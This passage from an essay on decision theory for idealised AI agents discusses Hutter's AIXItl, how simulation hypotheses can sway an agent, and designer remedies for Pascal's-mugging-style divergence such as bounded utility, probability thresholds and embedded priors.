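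Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, does not by itself protect an agent from implausible hypotheses. The agent will not bargain with other worlds, but if it believes that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward a certain action, it will expect that action to cause a reward and will act accordingly.

### AIXItl

Hutter proposed AIXItl as a version of AIXI that a computer could run in principle. He first considered limiting AIXI's hypotheses to environments with programs of at most l bits that run within t steps. The agent would still have to plan through every sequence of actions and responses. With two possible actions, two possible responses and 50 moves to look ahead, there are about 10^30 sequences. Hutter's guarantee for this design compares it only with agents that plan by the same brute force. He points out that brute-force chess programs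 play very badly when given a reasonable amount of time.

AIXItl searches through policies instead of environments. Each candidate is a program of at most l bits that has t steps per cycle to output an action and an estimate of its future reward. Before starting, AIXItl checks every possible proof up to a fixed length and keeps only the candidates proven never to overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle, it runs the remaining candidates on the history so far and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. If a candidate runs out of time, AIXItl sets its estimate to zero.

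Hutter proves that AIXItl's claimed reward is always at least as high as that of any candidate with a short enough proof. Each cycle takes about 2^l × t steps, or 10^39 if l is 100 and t is a billion. The initial search through proofs takes far longer, about 10^307 steps for proofs of 1,000 bits.

Bushnaq at first thought that his cut-off induction was the same method as AIXItl, until a commenter corrected him. Cut-off induction limits the programs that describe or predict the data, whereas AIXItl limits the programs that choose actions. AIXItl's proofs concern expected reward under the unbounded universal prior, so a world that takes 10^120 steps to compute keeps its full weight. Such a world can affect the choice of action if a short proof shows what reward it would give, and Hutter notes that these proofs can work "without explicitly executing these short and slow programs". A time limit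 therefore protects cut-off induction from worlds that run simulations, but the limits l and t do not protect AIXItl in the same way.

Requiring proofs also has drawbacks. A candidate that acts well but cannot justify a high claim loses to a worse one that can. The candidates must also be able to continue plans that others have started, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game.

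### Options for a designer

De Blanc lists several ways to make expected utility converge, such as shrinking the hypothesis class or using a utility function that no program can compute. For example, a utility equal to the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perceptions is unbounded but has a finite expected value. He suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest approach.

Suppose n lives have a utility of n/(n + 10^10), which never exceeds 1. With eight billion people alive, saving one more raises utility by about 3 × 10^−11. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people raises expected utility by at most about 6 × 10^−10, as much as saving about 18 lives for certain. The stranger's offer can still be worth more than a certain offer to save one life, but promising to save more people soon adds almost nothing to its value.

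The ceiling also makes the agent almost indifferent to real differences near it. This agent would refuse to trade a trillion lives for certain for a gamble on ten trillion or none if the chance of getting none was above 0.9%. Someone also has to choose the ceiling, and people who value every life equally will reject any choice. I still think a ceiling is the best available remedy for divergence, because it doesn't require an agent to believe anything without a reason. But it doesn't help when simulators hold most of the posterior weight, since they don't need enormous payoffs to influence the agent.

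A designer could instead tell the agent to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* tries to derive the threshold from the assumptions behind expected utility, and acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains. Which risks the agent ignores also depends on how it divides up its hypotheses. Suppose a disaster has a 1% probability and could happen at any of a billion equally likely moments. With a threshold of one in a billion, the agent prepares for the disaster if it considers it as a whole, but ignores it if it considers each moment separately.

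Yudkowsky suggests a more flexible rule for reasoners with limited computing power. If an agent sees strong evidence for something it had given a probability of 10^−100, it should ask whether that probability was too low to begin with, as well as multiplying it by the strength of the evidence. Only real evidence should trigger this reconsideration, since otherwise the stranger could ask the agent to imagine a hole in the sky and then demand the money. Yudkowsky admits that he has not fully specified the rule, and it gives up the coherence that Bayes' rule is supposed to guarantee.

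The remaining option is a prior that represents the agent as part of its world. Such a prior would remove much of the simulators' advantage in explaining why the data reach a reasoner at all. It would also help with ordinary dangers. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stops for good, before it has time to learn to recharge. An agent that knew it was a machine with a battery could work out in advance that it should recharge.

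This kind of prior is much harder to construct. No agent can run a complete model of a world that contains that agent, so it has to reason approximately about its own body and calculations. The designer must also decide which physical processes count as the agent, a question that AIXI avoids by treating actions and observations as signals across a fixed boundary. Even if the design succeeded, an agent with an unbounded utility function would still be vulnerable to the stranger's threat.
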